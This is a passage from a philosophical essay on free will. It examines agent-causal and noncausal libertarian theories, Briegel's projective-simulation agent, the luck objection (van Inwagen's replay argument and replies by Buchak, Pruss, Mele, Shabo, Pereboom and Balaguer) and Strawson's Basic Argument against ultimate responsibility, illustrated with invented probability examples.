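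Many people also suspect that agent causation requires something like a soul. Levy tries to fit it with physicalism by identifying the person with her brain. On his proposal, "agent exceptionalism", the laws of nature allow the brain, unlike any other physical object, to start bodily movements without anything having settled in advance that it would. It does so for reasons that are states of the brain. Levy admits that this is somewhat ad hoc. It probably also conflicts with the widespread belief that the physical state of an object and its surroundings, together with the laws of physics, can fully explain what the object does. He answers that our failure to understand how a brain could do this doesn't show that it can't, since we don't understand how brains produce consciousness either. That is a reasonable defence of the possibility, but it gives us no reason to believe that brains have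 this power.

Other philosophers don't treat people as an exception. Some hold that all causation is fundamentally causation by things, so the lightning itself causes the fire in the same sense that Maya causes her decision. Others hold that things and events both cause effects, but only together. Either view makes agent causation less mysterious but also much less special, because an electron whose behaviour is undetermined would be just as much the origin of what it does as Maya is. If Maya is free and the electron isn't, the explanation may have to be that she acts for a purpose, and a compatibilist can agree that purposes matter.

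### Choices without causes

Noncausal theories hold that a free choice doesn't need a cause, whether an event or a person. When philosophers assumed that causes guarantee their effects, anyone who wanted choices to be undetermined had to hold a view like this. Philosophers no longer have to assume that, but Carl Ginet, one of the main defenders of noncausal theories, gives another reason to hold one. He thinks that if earlier events caused Maya's choice without determining it, then it was just luck that the choice followed, so it was not up to her.

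What makes an uncaused event in Maya's mind something she *does*? Ginet answers that a basic action has a special feel, which he calls an "actish" quality. It seems to Maya as if she is directly making the event happen, although Ginet denies that she literally causes it. Hugh McCann instead says that an action is by nature spontaneous and intentional, and that nothing more basic can explain this. But someone could presumably produce an event with the right feel, or with the intentional character McCann describes, by stimulating Maya's brain, even if she had no desire to do anything of the kind. Such an event hardly seems to be an exercise of her control.

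Noncausal theories must also explain how people act for reasons. In an example of Ginet's, a woman enters the room where her friend is sleeping. She wants the glasses she left there, and she also wants to wake him for company, although she knows he needs to sleep. On Ginet's account, she goes in to get her glasses if, as she enters, she remembers wanting them and intends her entry to satisfy that desire, and she has no such intention about waking him. But suppose that her desire for company led her to enter, and her desire for the glasses played no part. Then it seems false that she went in for the glasses, whatever she intended. McCann himself notes that someone can have an intention like this and fail to carry it out.

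If free choices must be entirely uncaused, there may also be very few of them. In the encyclopedia's example, Tony goes out to buy chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he would have stayed at home, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request made his trip more likely and helps to explain it. Evidence like this normally shows that one thing is a cause of another, and much of what people do every day resembles Tony's trip.

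### Chance inside a memory

One can also ask how chance would have to fit into an agent's workings for its results to belong to that agent, without adding a special cause or removing causes altogether. The physicist Hans Briegel gives a possible answer with an artificial agent he designed. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2011) accepts that "random action is not the same as free action". A robot with a random program is as bound by its program as any other robot. He argues that the effect of chance depends on where in the agent it occurs.

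A roundworm responds to whatever is touching it now. An animal with a more complex memory can call up past experience without immediately moving, so it is less tied to the present, but its past may still determine what it does. Adding chance to its muscles would only make it jerk about. Briegel adds chance to its memory instead, in a process he calls *projective simulation*. The agent's memory is a network of "clips", which are very short fragments of things it has perceived and done. It works like this:

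1. Something the agent perceives activates a clip.
2. That clip activates one of its neighbours. Which one is a matter of chance, but some are more likely than others.
3. The activity wanders from clip to clip until it reaches one with a certain feature, which then has some probability of triggering a movement.
4. If the movement brings a reward, the links between clips change, so that similar sequences become more likely in future.

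The agent can also vary and combine clips at random. It might join a memory of losing a purse to a memory of a neighbour and so simulate the neighbour losing a purse, which never happened. An invented episode like this can lead to action just as a real memory can. The agent therefore acts partly on ideas it has produced itself, by trying out possible futures before it moves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya's mind works this way. Seeing the wallet has a 0.5 chance of activating a memory of losing her purse, which leads her to return the wallet. Otherwise it activates a memory of buying shoes. That memory has a 0.6 chance of leading her to keep the money and a 0.4 chance of activating the memory of her purse. So the chance that she returns the wallet is

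0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7.

If the owner's thanks then raise the chance that a wallet reminds her of her purse from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance that she returns the next wallet is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.76.

In Briegel's model, the odds at every step depend on what the agent has experienced and done, and the result changes the odds next time. A coin in her head with a 0.7 chance of landing heads would make her return wallets equally often, but its odds wouldn't depend on anything that had happened to her. The model's random steps are therefore part of the agent's own activity in a clear sense, and this requires neither a soul nor any new law of physics.

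Briegel classes his proposal with the two-stage models, but it has no separate stage at which the agent selects without chance. The same wandering process brings up possibilities and ends in action, so the model partly resembles both Musing Maya and Torn Maya. It also shares a problem with Dennett's model. If someone ran the program on an ordinary computer, using numbers that are patternless but determined, the agent would behave in much the same way in most situations, and the odds would still reflect its history. The steps are therefore the agent's own because of how its memory is organized, and genuine chance adds only an open future.

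Briegel doesn't claim to explain conscious choice or describe how a real brain works. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) defines agency as action based on an internal model, a much weaker condition than free will, and groups Briegel's idea with that definition. The simple version of his robot also can't question what counts as a reward. Diana could build one, choose its rewards and leave the rest to chance. Unlike the robot, Maya can at least sometimes ask whether the thanks and money that shaped her were worth wanting.

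## Does an undetermined step give a person control, or only luck?

According to the luck objection, if a choice is undetermined, its outcome is a matter of luck, not control. If Torn Maya returned the wallet, she could have kept it with exactly the same thoughts, and it is hard to say what she did to bring about one result rather than the other. Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, notes that versions of this objection have appeared over hundreds of years, and thinks that libertarian theories largely grew out of attempts to answer it.

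### God replays a choice

One of the best-known versions comes from Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will himself. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets events unfold again. He does this a thousand times.

Sometimes Alice lies and sometimes she tells the truth, and van Inwagen thinks the proportions will almost certainly settle down as the replays go on. They might settle at 30 per cent lies and 70 per cent truths, but he takes the simplest case, in which they are about equal. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), an article that quotes him at length, gives his figures: 53 truths and 48 lies after a hundred replays, and 493 truths and 508 lies after a thousand. (The totals come to 101 and 1,001, presumably because he counts the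 original choice.)

Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, quote van Inwagen's next step. Anyone who has watched 726 replays will have the "inescapable impression" that what happens in the 727th will be due simply to chance. Nothing is special about the 727th replay, so the same is true of all of them. It is also true of Alice's original choice, since she was in the same state then, and it would have been true even if God had never replayed anything. So if her choice was undetermined, whether she lied was a matter of chance, and van Inwagen can't see how such a choice could be free.

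Van Inwagen thinks it doesn't help to add that Alice herself, rather than some event in her, caused her choice. Speaks (2009) explains why in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. Suppose Alice directly causes either a brain event that guarantees she will lie or one that guarantees she will tell the truth. If God replays this repeatedly, she will sometimes cause the first event and sometimes the second, and which one she causes next time seems just as random as before.

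### Must a free choice have odds?

Van Inwagen expects the proportions to settle down because of the law of large numbers. Suppose each replay independently has the same probability *p* of ending in a lie. Then for any margin *e* greater than zero, however small,

P(the proportion of lies differs from *p* by more than *e*) → 0 as the number of replays grows.

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, points out that the law applies only if there is a fixed probability *p* to begin with. Van Inwagen can't use it to show that Alice's lying has a fixed probability, because he has to assume this in order to use it. For all he says, Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on:

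| Replays so far | Lies so far | Proportion of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 90.9% |

The proportion swings between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Buchak argues that nothing in the story makes such a sequence even unlikely. A libertarian can therefore agree that a choice with a definite chance isn't free, and hold that free choices have no definite chance.

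This is a good objection to van Inwagen's argument, but it doesn't give Alice any control. Even if Torn Maya had no definite chance of returning the wallet, instead of a 0.7 chance, the same thoughts could still have led to either choice. Without probabilities, a libertarian also can't say that Maya's upbringing influenced her choice by making it more likely, and needs another account of how reasons and upbringing can influence a choice without settling it.

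Other libertarians accept that choices have probabilities but deny that these reduce a person's control. Timothy O'Connor says that he might have a 0.8 probability of deciding to join his students at the pub and still be fully able to resist. The probability predicts how often he would go over many similar evenings, but he decides what happens on each one. Bernáth and Tőzsér reply that control over each choice can't be separated from control over the overall pattern. If Alice controls the result of every replay, she also controls the proportion of lies across the whole sequence, which leaves nothing for her probability to explain. They conclude that libertarians who want control with no role for chance should do without probabilities, as Buchak suggests.

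### What pattern would show that Alice was in control?

Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, asks what else we could have hoped to see. The proportion of lies can settle at some value between 0 and 1, Alice can do the same thing every time, or the proportion can fail to settle. Let C be the claim that Alice controls her choice. Before anyone watches the replays,

P(C) = P(C | settles) × P(settles) + P(C | same every time) × P(same every time) + P(C | never settles) × P(never settles).

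P(C) is a weighted average of the probabilities of C given each of the three results, so the results can't all make C less likely. If van Inwagen is right that a settled proportion is evidence against control, at least one of the other results must be evidence for it.

Pruss thinks neither alternative to a settled proportion would give Alice control. If she does the same thing in every replay, that suggests her character or something outside her compels her. If the proportion never settles, the results are even messier than a series of coin tosses. They might follow a pattern, as in Buchak's example, but Alice couldn't be producing it on purpose, because each replay wipes out her memory of the last. So a settled proportion can't count against control.

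A compatibilist will disagree about the case where Alice does the same thing every time. If a man's daughter fell into a river and he dived in after her in all of a thousand replays, a compatibilist would say that he was in control and knew what mattered to him. On that view, doing the same thing every time favours control, and the other two patterns can count against it. Pruss's argument therefore works much better against incompatibilists like van Inwagen than against compatibilists.

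Van Inwagen could also answer that the replays are imagined, so they aren't evidence in the ordinary sense. They help us notice that nothing in Alice before her original choice favoured the truth strongly enough to rule out the lie.

### Two worlds with the same past

In that case the argument shouldn't need replays. Alfred Mele discusses a version without them, though he rejects its conclusion. Suppose Torn Maya returns the wallet. Because her choice was undetermined, there is a possible world where she keeps it, even though everything up to the moment of choice is exactly as it is in ours. Her character, thoughts and efforts up to then are the same in both worlds. So nothing about her explains the difference, which is just luck, and she can't be responsible for her choice. This version doesn't use probabilities, so Buchak's reply doesn't affect it.

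Some theologians, following the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, believe that there is a fact about what each person would freely do in each exact situation. They would say that Maya would never have kept the wallet. If they are right, Alice does the same thing in every replay, and her choice no longer looks random. In *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, Hartman responds by considering situations that differ from Alice's only in something irrelevant, such as a swerve of dust before the Big Bang. She could easily lie in some of these situations and tell the truth in others, for no reason that has anything to do with her.

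Robert Kane once denied that two worlds could be exactly alike, as the argument requires. He compared a torn person's effort of will to a particle with no exact position, so there is no exact effort for both worlds to share. His critics reply that the worlds need only be as alike as possible. They could even leave out the second world and say that nothing before Maya's choice explains why she chose one way and not the other.

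According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another reply is that her reasons do account for her choice. If she returns the wallet, her concern for the owner made that choice more likely and caused it. If she keeps it, her wish for the money did the same for that choice. So returning the wallet isn't luck in the way finding it was. But she has both reasons, equally strong, in both worlds, so they don't explain why she acted on one rather than the other. It is less clear whether she needs such an explanation to be in control, and Laura Ekstrom doubts that she does.

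In reply, Mele builds on his suggestion that people can be responsible for the odds of their own choices. A person's first free choices have no earlier ones to shape their odds, but young children are only slightly responsible for anything they do. Suppose a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, though there was a chance until then that he would. Mele finds it implausible that the boy deserves no credit. Responsibility can then grow over a lifetime of such choices.

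The boy's control can grow only if he had a little over that first choice, because adding up choices he didn't control wouldn't give him any. Mele's example makes it plausible that the boy deserves some credit for not snatching the toy, but a compatibilist can agree and say he deserves it because he understood that snatching was wrong and acted on that. The chance that he would take the toy needn't have contributed anything.

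Believers in agent causation reply that the objection overlooks what control is. If Maya herself causes her choice, causing it is controlling it, and the difference between the two worlds is that she used her control differently. O'Connor asks, "So wherein lies the luck?" Hartman thinks the debate between van Inwagen and those who reply this way ends in a clash of intuitions.

### Clara and the hidden randomizer

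The question is hard partly because "chance" and "luck" have several meanings. Ekstrom made this objection to van Inwagen in 2003. A "chance" event can mean any event whose probability was less than 1. Undetermined choices are chance events in this sense, but it isn't obvious that such events can't be free. A "chance" event can also mean one that happens without intention or purpose. Such events aren't free, but an undetermined choice can still be intentional or purposeful.

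In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo therefore makes an argument that uses neither word. In the example, Clara stands in front of a machine called the Randomizer, and she accepts a bet if she turns its key. She doubles her money if a red light comes on and loses it if a white light does. Each light has a probability of 0.5, and once she has turned the key, nobody thinks it is up to her which one comes on.

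Clara doesn't know that scientists put a smaller device in her head a month ago, during a root canal. The device has a 0.5 probability of working. If it works, it scrambles the signals in the parts of her brain that are weighing the decision, then jolts them so that she is equally likely to turn the key or leave it. If it fails, her own deliberation happens to give each choice a probability of 0.5 too. The device can work or fail, and she can turn the key or leave it, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 0.25.

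Suppose she turns the key. Shabo argues:

1. If the device worked, her choice was no more up to her than which light came on.
2. It was not up to her which light came on.
3. So if the device worked, her choice was not up to her.
4. If her choice was not up to her when the device worked, it is not up to her when the device fails either.
5. So even when the device fails, her choice is not up to her.

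Libertarians will probably reject step 4. When the device fails, Clara makes up her own mind and acts on her reasons, and when it works she arguably does neither. Shabo accepts this difference but says it's the wrong kind, because Clara can make a choice and act on one of two sets of reasons without it being up to her which set prevails or which choice she makes.

The libertarian has a point here. Shabo's device breaks the connection between Clara's reasons and what she does, so it isn't surprising that we find her less free when it works. But that connection would also be intact if her deliberation had determined her choice, so it can't be what an undetermined step adds. Some libertarians also argue against compatibilists that there is no relevant difference between Professor Plum, whose brain scientists manipulate, and an ordinary determined man. It would be awkward for them to reject step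 4 by insisting on a relevant difference in Clara's case.

Shabo thinks libertarians need to explain how an undetermined choice can be up to the person who makes it, and that until they do, free will remains a mystery, as van Inwagen says. He doesn't claim to have proved that undetermined choices can't be free.

### What settles a torn decision?

Derk Pereboom raises the problem for any theory on which only events, such as a person's having a certain desire, cause choices, and those events leave the choice open. In his *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, a woman has moral reasons for one decision and equally strong self-interested reasons for another. The events that could cause either decision leave both equally likely, so they don't settle which one she makes. These theories allow no other causes, so nothing settles it, including the woman herself, and this is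 the sense in which the agent disappears. Pereboom concludes that she lacks the control that responsibility requires. He thinks the problem also arises when the reasons are unequal in strength, as Torn Maya's are.

By "settling" Pereboom means both determining which action occurs and making the difference to which one occurs. He thinks even a determined person can do this, if certain reasons she has cause the action and their absence would not have caused it. Taken literally, though, this seems to cover Torn Maya too, because her concern for the owner caused her to return the wallet and its absence wouldn't have. To exclude her, Pereboom has to require that her reasons *determine* what she does. A libertarian can then reply that Pereboom has only pointed out that her choice was undetermined, which the libertarian already knew. Mele (2024) also focuses on settling in his criticism of the argument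 in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*.

Randolph Clarke answers that when a person makes a decision, the decision settles at that moment which option they choose. Pereboom objects that control over a decision is supposed to depend on what causes it, and a decision doesn't cause itself. He accepts that his argument doesn't apply to agent causation, in which the person has a causal role beyond that of the events.

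Balaguer defends a view close to Clarke's. He considers "torn decisions", in which someone has reasons for several options, has no belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. Ralph, for example, can't decide between chocolate pie and apple pie, and picks chocolate. Suppose each option had a probability of about 0.5, and nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thoughts significantly influenced which he picked. Balaguer argues that Ralph then made the decision himself, because his own conscious choice settled the matter and nothing made him choose as he did. Balaguer thinks this is enough for Ralph to have controlled the decision, and that Ralph would still be the one choosing each time if God replayed it a hundred times.

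On this view, the undetermined step rules out something that would destroy control, but doesn't itself produce control. If Ralph's conscious reasons are evenly balanced and something still determines that he will pick chocolate, it must be something outside those reasons, perhaps an unconscious compulsion or a brain event he knows nothing about. Balaguer claims that when nothing of that kind determines the choice, the choice is Ralph's.

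This is a real advantage if the alternative is a compulsion, but it's less clear that every hidden influence destroys control. If Ralph picks chocolate because of a forgotten childhood liking for it, he hardly seems to have lost control of his choice. When his conscious reasons clearly favour chocolate, they can determine his choice by themselves, so he doesn't need an undetermined step to keep other causes out. Showing that nothing else settled the choice also doesn't show that Ralph settled it. Balaguer replies that there may be several kinds of control, not all of which require the person to cause the result, and that the kind Ralph has is still worth wanting.

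### Succeeding at one of two aims

Kane later answered that the businesswoman, like the man who broke the glass table, succeeded at something she was trying to do, whichever choice she made.

This shows that an undetermined result can be a person's own doing. But suppose a woman at a fair throws a ball with each hand at two different prizes, and hitting one makes the other drop out of reach. She is trying to win both, so whichever she wins, she wins on purpose. Yet a puff of wind may have settled which one she won. She has control over winning a prize but not over which one, and Kane's critics suspect that the businesswoman is in the same position.

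Kane could say that the cases differ because the businesswoman's choice also settles which option she wants more, whereas winning a teddy bear doesn't make the woman at the fair prefer it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on his account, this preference results from the choice. If people control a choice through what produces it, a preference that results from the choice can't give them control over it.

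### Does free will need determinism?

Some philosophers have gone further and argued that free will requires determinism. In 1934, R. E. Hobart called free will inconceivable without it. The argument is that people control what they do through their reasoning. If Maya's reasons determine what she concludes, and her conclusion determines what she does, then she controls what she does. If either step is undetermined, she might do something she has no good reason to do.

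Chance certainly can disrupt reasoning. Suppose Maya goes through five steps to work out how to find the wallet's owner, and each step has a 0.9 chance of going as it should. The chance that they all do is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

But this shows only that she needs to be reliable. If each step had a 0.999999 chance of going right, the chance of all five going right would be about 0.999995, and it would be strange to say that the remaining five-in-a-million chance of failure took away her free will. Engineers don't think a bridge is out of control just because quantum mechanics gives it a tiny chance of collapsing.

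Chance also reduces control less at some stages of a decision than at others. As Mele argued, it takes away almost no control if it affects only which thoughts come to mind, as with Musing Maya's memory of her brother. Chance in the decision itself isn't always harmful either. Pereboom suggests that even someone whose choices are all determined could use some mental equivalent of throwing dice when their reasons are evenly balanced. So free will doesn't require determinism, though it probably does require most of our thinking to be free of chance.

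In *The Paradox of Freedom*, Kokko (2025) argues that to the extent that chance affects a choice, it works against the person's control, and that our only reason to want it there is intuition. The first claim seems right about someone who has already reached a conclusion, but it is harder to accept about someone who is still torn, because her reasons don't yet favour either option enough for chance to work against them.

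### A piano in the cell

Incompatibilists have a better answer to the second part. Christopher Franklin and Ekstrom say that an undetermined step gives people the opportunity to do otherwise, which they need to control which option they take. If the consequence argument is sound, determinism removes this opportunity, so their answer rests on more than intuition. But the opportunity alone doesn't give a person control. Bringing a piano into the cell lets the locked-up pianist play without making her any better at it, and someone who had never learned still couldn't play.

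Pereboom used to argue that if people whose choices are determined lack the control needed for responsibility, merely making their choices undetermined couldn't supply it. Franklin persuaded him that it might, if people already have a power of their own to cause what they do. Determinism could then be what keeps this power from making them responsible.

So an undetermined step removes an obstacle to control if determinism is one, and otherwise adds nothing. Either way, the control itself has to come from Maya's reasoning or from some special power to cause her choices. If it comes from her reasoning, Torn Maya controls whether she acts for reasons she understands, but it's hard to see how she controls which reasons she acts on. If it comes from a special power, the undetermined step allows her to use it, but we need independent grounds for thinking she has it.

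This gives compatibilists little support, because Torn Maya may have everything they require. Suppose they would blame a determined Maya for keeping the wallet when she knew what the loss would mean to its owner. Torn Maya knows this just as well, and if she keeps the wallet, the 0.7 chance that she would return it is a poor excuse.

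## Can anyone be the ultimate source of a choice, with or without chance?

The luck objection is about luck at the moment of choice, but luck also shaped Maya long before she found the wallet. She didn't choose her parents, her temperament or the lessons that taught her to care about other people. The impossibilist Galen Strawson thinks this earlier luck is enough to show that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

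### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his reasoning the Basic Argument. Its core is that nothing can be the cause of itself, and that people would have to cause themselves, at least in some mental respects, to be truly responsible for what they do. He gives several longer versions, which come to this:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are, mentally speaking.
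2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. You could have made that choice only if you already had some values or preferences to choose by.
5. So you must be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, which means you must have chosen them too, using values you had before that.
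6. This series has no first step, and nobody can complete an infinite series of choices.
7. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

Maya returned the wallet because she cared more about its owner than about the money. She had helped to make herself like that by owning up about the broken window at sixteen. Suppose she owned up because she hated to see someone else take the blame, and that this feeling had grown stronger when, at eleven, she decided to defend a friend from bullies. She decided to do that because, even at six, other children's tears upset her. She had never chosen to be a child like that. It came from her genes and from the way her parents treated her before she could have any say in it.

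Another version of Strawson's argument starts with heredity and early experience, which make people what they are at first and for which nobody is responsible. People can change themselves later, but which changes they try to make, and how well they succeed, depend on what they are already like. Strawson concludes in *The Bounds of Freedom* (2002) that how you are is, "in every last detail, a matter of luck".

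Strawson says the argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with. Only two rejected it in fifteen years. Both were religious, and they argued that we know too little to rule out true responsibility. But people who haven't just heard the argument may react differently. Most of the Florida students held Barney responsible for returning a wallet, although his upbringing had made him honest.

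### Heaven and hell

Strawson explains "ultimate" responsibility with the story of heaven and hell, which makes sense even to people who believe in neither. If people have ultimate responsibility, it at least makes sense to suppose that it could be just to punish some of them with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. He also says, less dramatically, that if people have it, punishment and reward could be fair even if they had no practical benefits.

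That is close to what other philosophers call basic desert. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman suggests leaving out the reference to hell. This seems sensible, because someone could think a murderer deserves blame, and not just because blaming him does some good, without thinking anyone could deserve to suffer forever.

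Strawson accepts that punishment may be necessary in practice, and that people can have the kind of responsibility compatibilists describe. But he thinks that, ultimately, punishing people for what they do is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour.

Strawson doesn't expect anyone to stop *feeling* ultimately responsible. Suppose you are going to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone outside the shop is collecting money for Oxfam. What you do next seems completely up to you. Strawson thinks it will seem that way even if you believe in determinism or accept the Basic Argument.

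Strawson quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, who mocked this idea of freedom in 1886. Nietzsche thought that people who want to bear the whole responsibility for their actions, and "to absolve God, the world, ancestors, chance, and society", want to be the cause of themselves. He compared them to Baron Münchhausen, the hero of tall tales, pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Nietzsche's list includes chance. If Maya has to take over responsibility from everything that isn't her, that includes undetermined events.

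It isn't clear that anyone should want to be the cause of themselves, even if they could be. Like Yudkowsky's Author\* control, it would mean choosing all of one's values without using any values one already had. In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick argues that a self with no values would have no basis for choosing and no particular tendency to choose well. He prefers a modest kind of self-shaping, in which people strengthen some of their concerns by acting and reflecting on them. He can't think of any important interest or love of his own that took hold without his actions contributing to it.

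Strawson would say that earlier desires led to those actions. Klemick answers that earlier actions also shaped those desires. This is a fair point about adults, but babies want things before they have done anything to shape their desires. So modest self-shaping doesn't give anyone ultimate responsibility in Strawson's sense, though it may be more worth having than self-creation.

### Why Strawson thinks chance is useless

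Strawson thinks it absurd that random events, for which a person isn't responsible, could help make her responsible for how she is. Even if the past left open whether Maya would own up at sixteen, her character still explains why owning up appealed to her and how hard she tried. Strawson traces that character to things she didn't choose. If nothing explains the rest of what happened, she can't take credit for that either. The same reasoning applies if the undetermined step comes in her decision about the wallet.

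Some libertarians imagine a self separate from the person's character. Maya's character might incline her to return the wallet, but her self considers this inclination and is free to reject it. Strawson objects that the same problem arises for the self. Either it decides as it does because of its own nature, and must be responsible for that nature to be responsible for the decision, or chance plays a part.

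In *Underestimating the World*, Stoljar objects that Strawson treats "undetermined" as if it meant "random". Every event is either determined or not determined, but it doesn't follow that every event is either determined or random. The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks free actions are neither, and that we may never understand what they are. Stoljar suggests that Strawson overestimates how much we know about the forms indeterminism can take.

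He is right about the logic, but Strawson can make his point without the word "random". If Maya's choice was undetermined, Strawson can ask what made her responsible for its going one way rather than the other. "Something we don't understand" may be the true answer, but it isn't a reason to think that an undetermined step would help.

### Responsibility for what explains an act

Most critics reject step 2, which moves from "you do what you do because of the way you are" to "you must be responsible for the way you are". Stoljar gives the example of Mildred, a mild woman who swears at her neighbour. If "the way she is" means her character, she swore in spite of it. If it means whatever explains her swearing, it could include complicated facts about her that nobody knows about. She isn't responsible for those facts, but she may well agree that she is responsible for swearing.

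Stoljar also points out that if he is a free agent, being free is part of what he is. He isn't responsible for being a free agent, because he was born that way, yet a free agent is responsible for what he freely does.

John Martin Fischer, as Hartman reports, objects that nobody controls everything their actions depend on. Maya couldn't have returned the wallet if a meteorite had destroyed the earth that morning, and she had no control over whether one would. It would be silly to say that this takes away her responsibility.

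But step 2 of Strawson's argument requires Maya to be responsible for only some of the mental features that explain what she did. Hartman notes that Michael Istvan has defended Strawson on this point. The same point weakens the example of Mildred, who needn't be responsible for every obscure fact about herself. Strawson asks how she could be responsible for swearing if she were responsible for none of the features that led her to do it.

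Hartman lists Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele among the philosophers who think that even this requires more than common sense does. A good test is Mele's example of a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy. The boy has had no chance to form his character, so if he deserves even a little credit, step 2 is false.

### Two strands of common sense

Strawson supports step 2 mainly by arguing that it is part of ordinary thought. He quotes John Patten, a British education minister, who found it "self-evident" that people choose between being good and being bad as they grow up. He also cites Kant, Sartre and Kane. Hartman replies that the opposite idea is also part of ordinary thought. In one of his examples, two judges would both take a bribe if offered one, but only one gets an offer. In another, two people would both help a beggar if they had been brought up well, but only one was,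 and only she stops to help.

Most of us blame a judge who took a bribe more than one who was never offered one, and give more praise to a woman who helped than to a man who walked past. Many of us also feel that people shouldn't get more praise or blame because of things they couldn't control. These reactions conflict, and only the second supports step 2.

Strawson agrees that people are drawn both ways. He says we tend to feel responsible for our characters, but we also feel that being aware of a choice is enough to make us responsible for it, wherever our characters came from. He thinks the Basic Argument shows that this second feeling is mistaken. But that feeling contradicts step 2 of the argument, so he needs another reason to trust one feeling over the other.

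Hartman suggests that step 2 seems plausible because people generalize from unusual cases. In an example of Susan Wolf's, JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator, who gives him a special education and takes him along to work. He grows up to have people tortured on a whim. His upbringing left him badly placed to see what is wrong with this, so he seems less than fully responsible. But not all luck in how we are works like that:

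- Some of it damages a person's ability to recognize moral reasons or to act on them, as JoJo's upbringing did.
- Some of it provides this ability. Nobody could freely choose to acquire it, because they would need it in order to choose freely.
- Most of it does neither. For example, a person may just happen to like green curry.

If Hartman is right, we shouldn't conclude from JoJo's case that luck in Maya's upbringing makes her less responsible, because her parents helped her see why the owner's loss mattered. Hartman admits, however, that this only explains why step 2 might seem true if it is false. An ability could be necessary for responsibility in one way and still rule out responsibility in another, because the person didn't choose to have it.

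He also argues that nobody could meet Strawson's demand, not even an immortal person who had made infinitely many choices. She would still need some choice that first made her responsible, but to be responsible for that choice, she would already have to be responsible for the character behind it. Hartman concludes that the demand is either an implausible condition for the responsibility we think we have, or a condition for a kind of responsibility we never thought we had.

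Strawson can answer that people sometimes believe in impossible things. We know there are no round squares because we understand what one would have to be. This shows that the idea of ultimate responsibility could make sense, but not that ordinary people have it. When Patten said that each of us chooses whether to be good or bad, he probably didn't mean that we also choose the values we use to make that choice, and the earlier values we use to choose those.

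### Where can responsibility begin?

Kane's self-forming actions are meant to stop the regress. He requires Maya to be responsible only for what is *sufficient* for her actions, so if nothing made it certain that she would own up at sixteen, the requirement goes no further back than that choice. In his essay *Free Will*, Kane acknowledges Nietzsche's mockery and says that this kind of freedom will probably look like a contradiction unless people learn to think about it in new ways.

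Kane accepts that Maya's existing character shaped her effort to own up. If that effort then improved her character, and its success was partly undetermined, Strawson still asks, "why am I not merely lucky?" He also says that Kane appears to accept step 2, but Hartman thinks this is very doubtful, since Kane allows some free actions that don't depend on responsibility for earlier ones. So Strawson hasn't shown that Kane contradicts himself. His question about luck is still a good one, but it repeats the luck objection, and the regress adds nothing to it.

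Kershnar and Kelly, in *Responsibility-Foundation*, argue that responsibility is impossible even if Strawson's argument fails. They say responsibility would have to begin with something that makes a person responsible by itself, and the only plausible candidates are her psychology and her decisions. Suppose someone creates an adult woman, Suzie Instant, in a moment. They think she isn't responsible for what she does straight afterwards, because she had no part in forming her psychology. They argue that a decision couldn't make her responsible either, because it would be random if it were unconnected to her psychology, and otherwise it would come from a psychology she wasn't responsible for.

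They also deny that a psychology and a decision could together do what neither can do alone. They compare this to value. If each thing in a series is valuable only as a means to something else, the series needs something that is valuable in itself. But many things have features that none of their parts have, as a tune is made of notes that are not themselves tunes. Similarly, Suzie might be responsible for a decision because she made it while understanding the reasons for and against it, even though neither the understanding nor the decision would be enough on its own.

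Suzie does seem less responsible in her first minute than she would after a year. Kershnar and Kelly similarly say that a woman whose psychology comes from manipulation may seem responsible for it with enough time, because by then she has endorsed it or chosen to keep it. But she has to use that same psychology to endorse it or choose to keep it. If this can still make the psychology hers, people can be responsible without having chosen the values they start with.

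### Growing responsible

Like Mele, Hartman thinks responsibility can grow from small beginnings, and he takes this to be the common-sense view. On this view, a child is slightly responsible for her first choices. Those choices affect her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for her character too, and this makes her more responsible for later choices.

We can use invented numbers to see where he and Strawson disagree. Let *aₙ* be Maya's responsibility for her *n*th significant choice, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). On Strawson's view, she can't be more responsible for a choice than for the character that led to it, or more responsible for that character than for the earlier choices that formed it. She has no responsibility for the character she starts with, so *a₁* = 0. Therefore *a₂* = 0, and so on for the rest of her life.

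Suppose instead that she has a responsibility of 0.1 for her first choice, and that each later choice closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Then

*aₙ* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which gives about 0.65 for her tenth choice and 0.96 for her thirtieth. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. The whole dispute is about whether *a₁* can be more than 0 when she isn't responsible for anything that explains her first choice.

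I think responsibility can arise without earlier responsibility. We don't normally expect a new ability to come from an earlier exercise of the same ability. A child's first sentence is hers even though she didn't choose her language or learn it by speaking sentences. A defender of Strawson will say that deserving blame is different from speaking, and perhaps it is, but then we need a reason to believe that responsibility can come only from earlier responsibility. Strawson's regress argument assumes this, so it can't be used to prove it.

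### What happens to the origination argument?

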